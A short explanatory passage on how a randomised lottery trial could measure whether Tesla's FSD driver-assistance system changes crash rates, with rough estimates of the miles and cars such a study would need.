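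No study has assigned supervision at random. Waymo chooses the streets its taxis use, and owners choose when to switch a supervised system on.

A randomised study is feasible, however. Some drivers get FSD as a free trial, according to NHTSA's letter to Tesla. Tesla could offer these trials by lottery and compare all crashes, whether or not FSD was on, between drivers who were offered a trial and drivers who weren't. At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, detecting a 20% difference would take about 90 million miles in each group, or about 7,500 cars driving 12,000 miles each in a year. If people used FSD for only a third of their miles, the overall difference would shrink and each group would need roughly ten times as many cars. Even then, the study would need only about 5% of Tesla's American cars with FSD.
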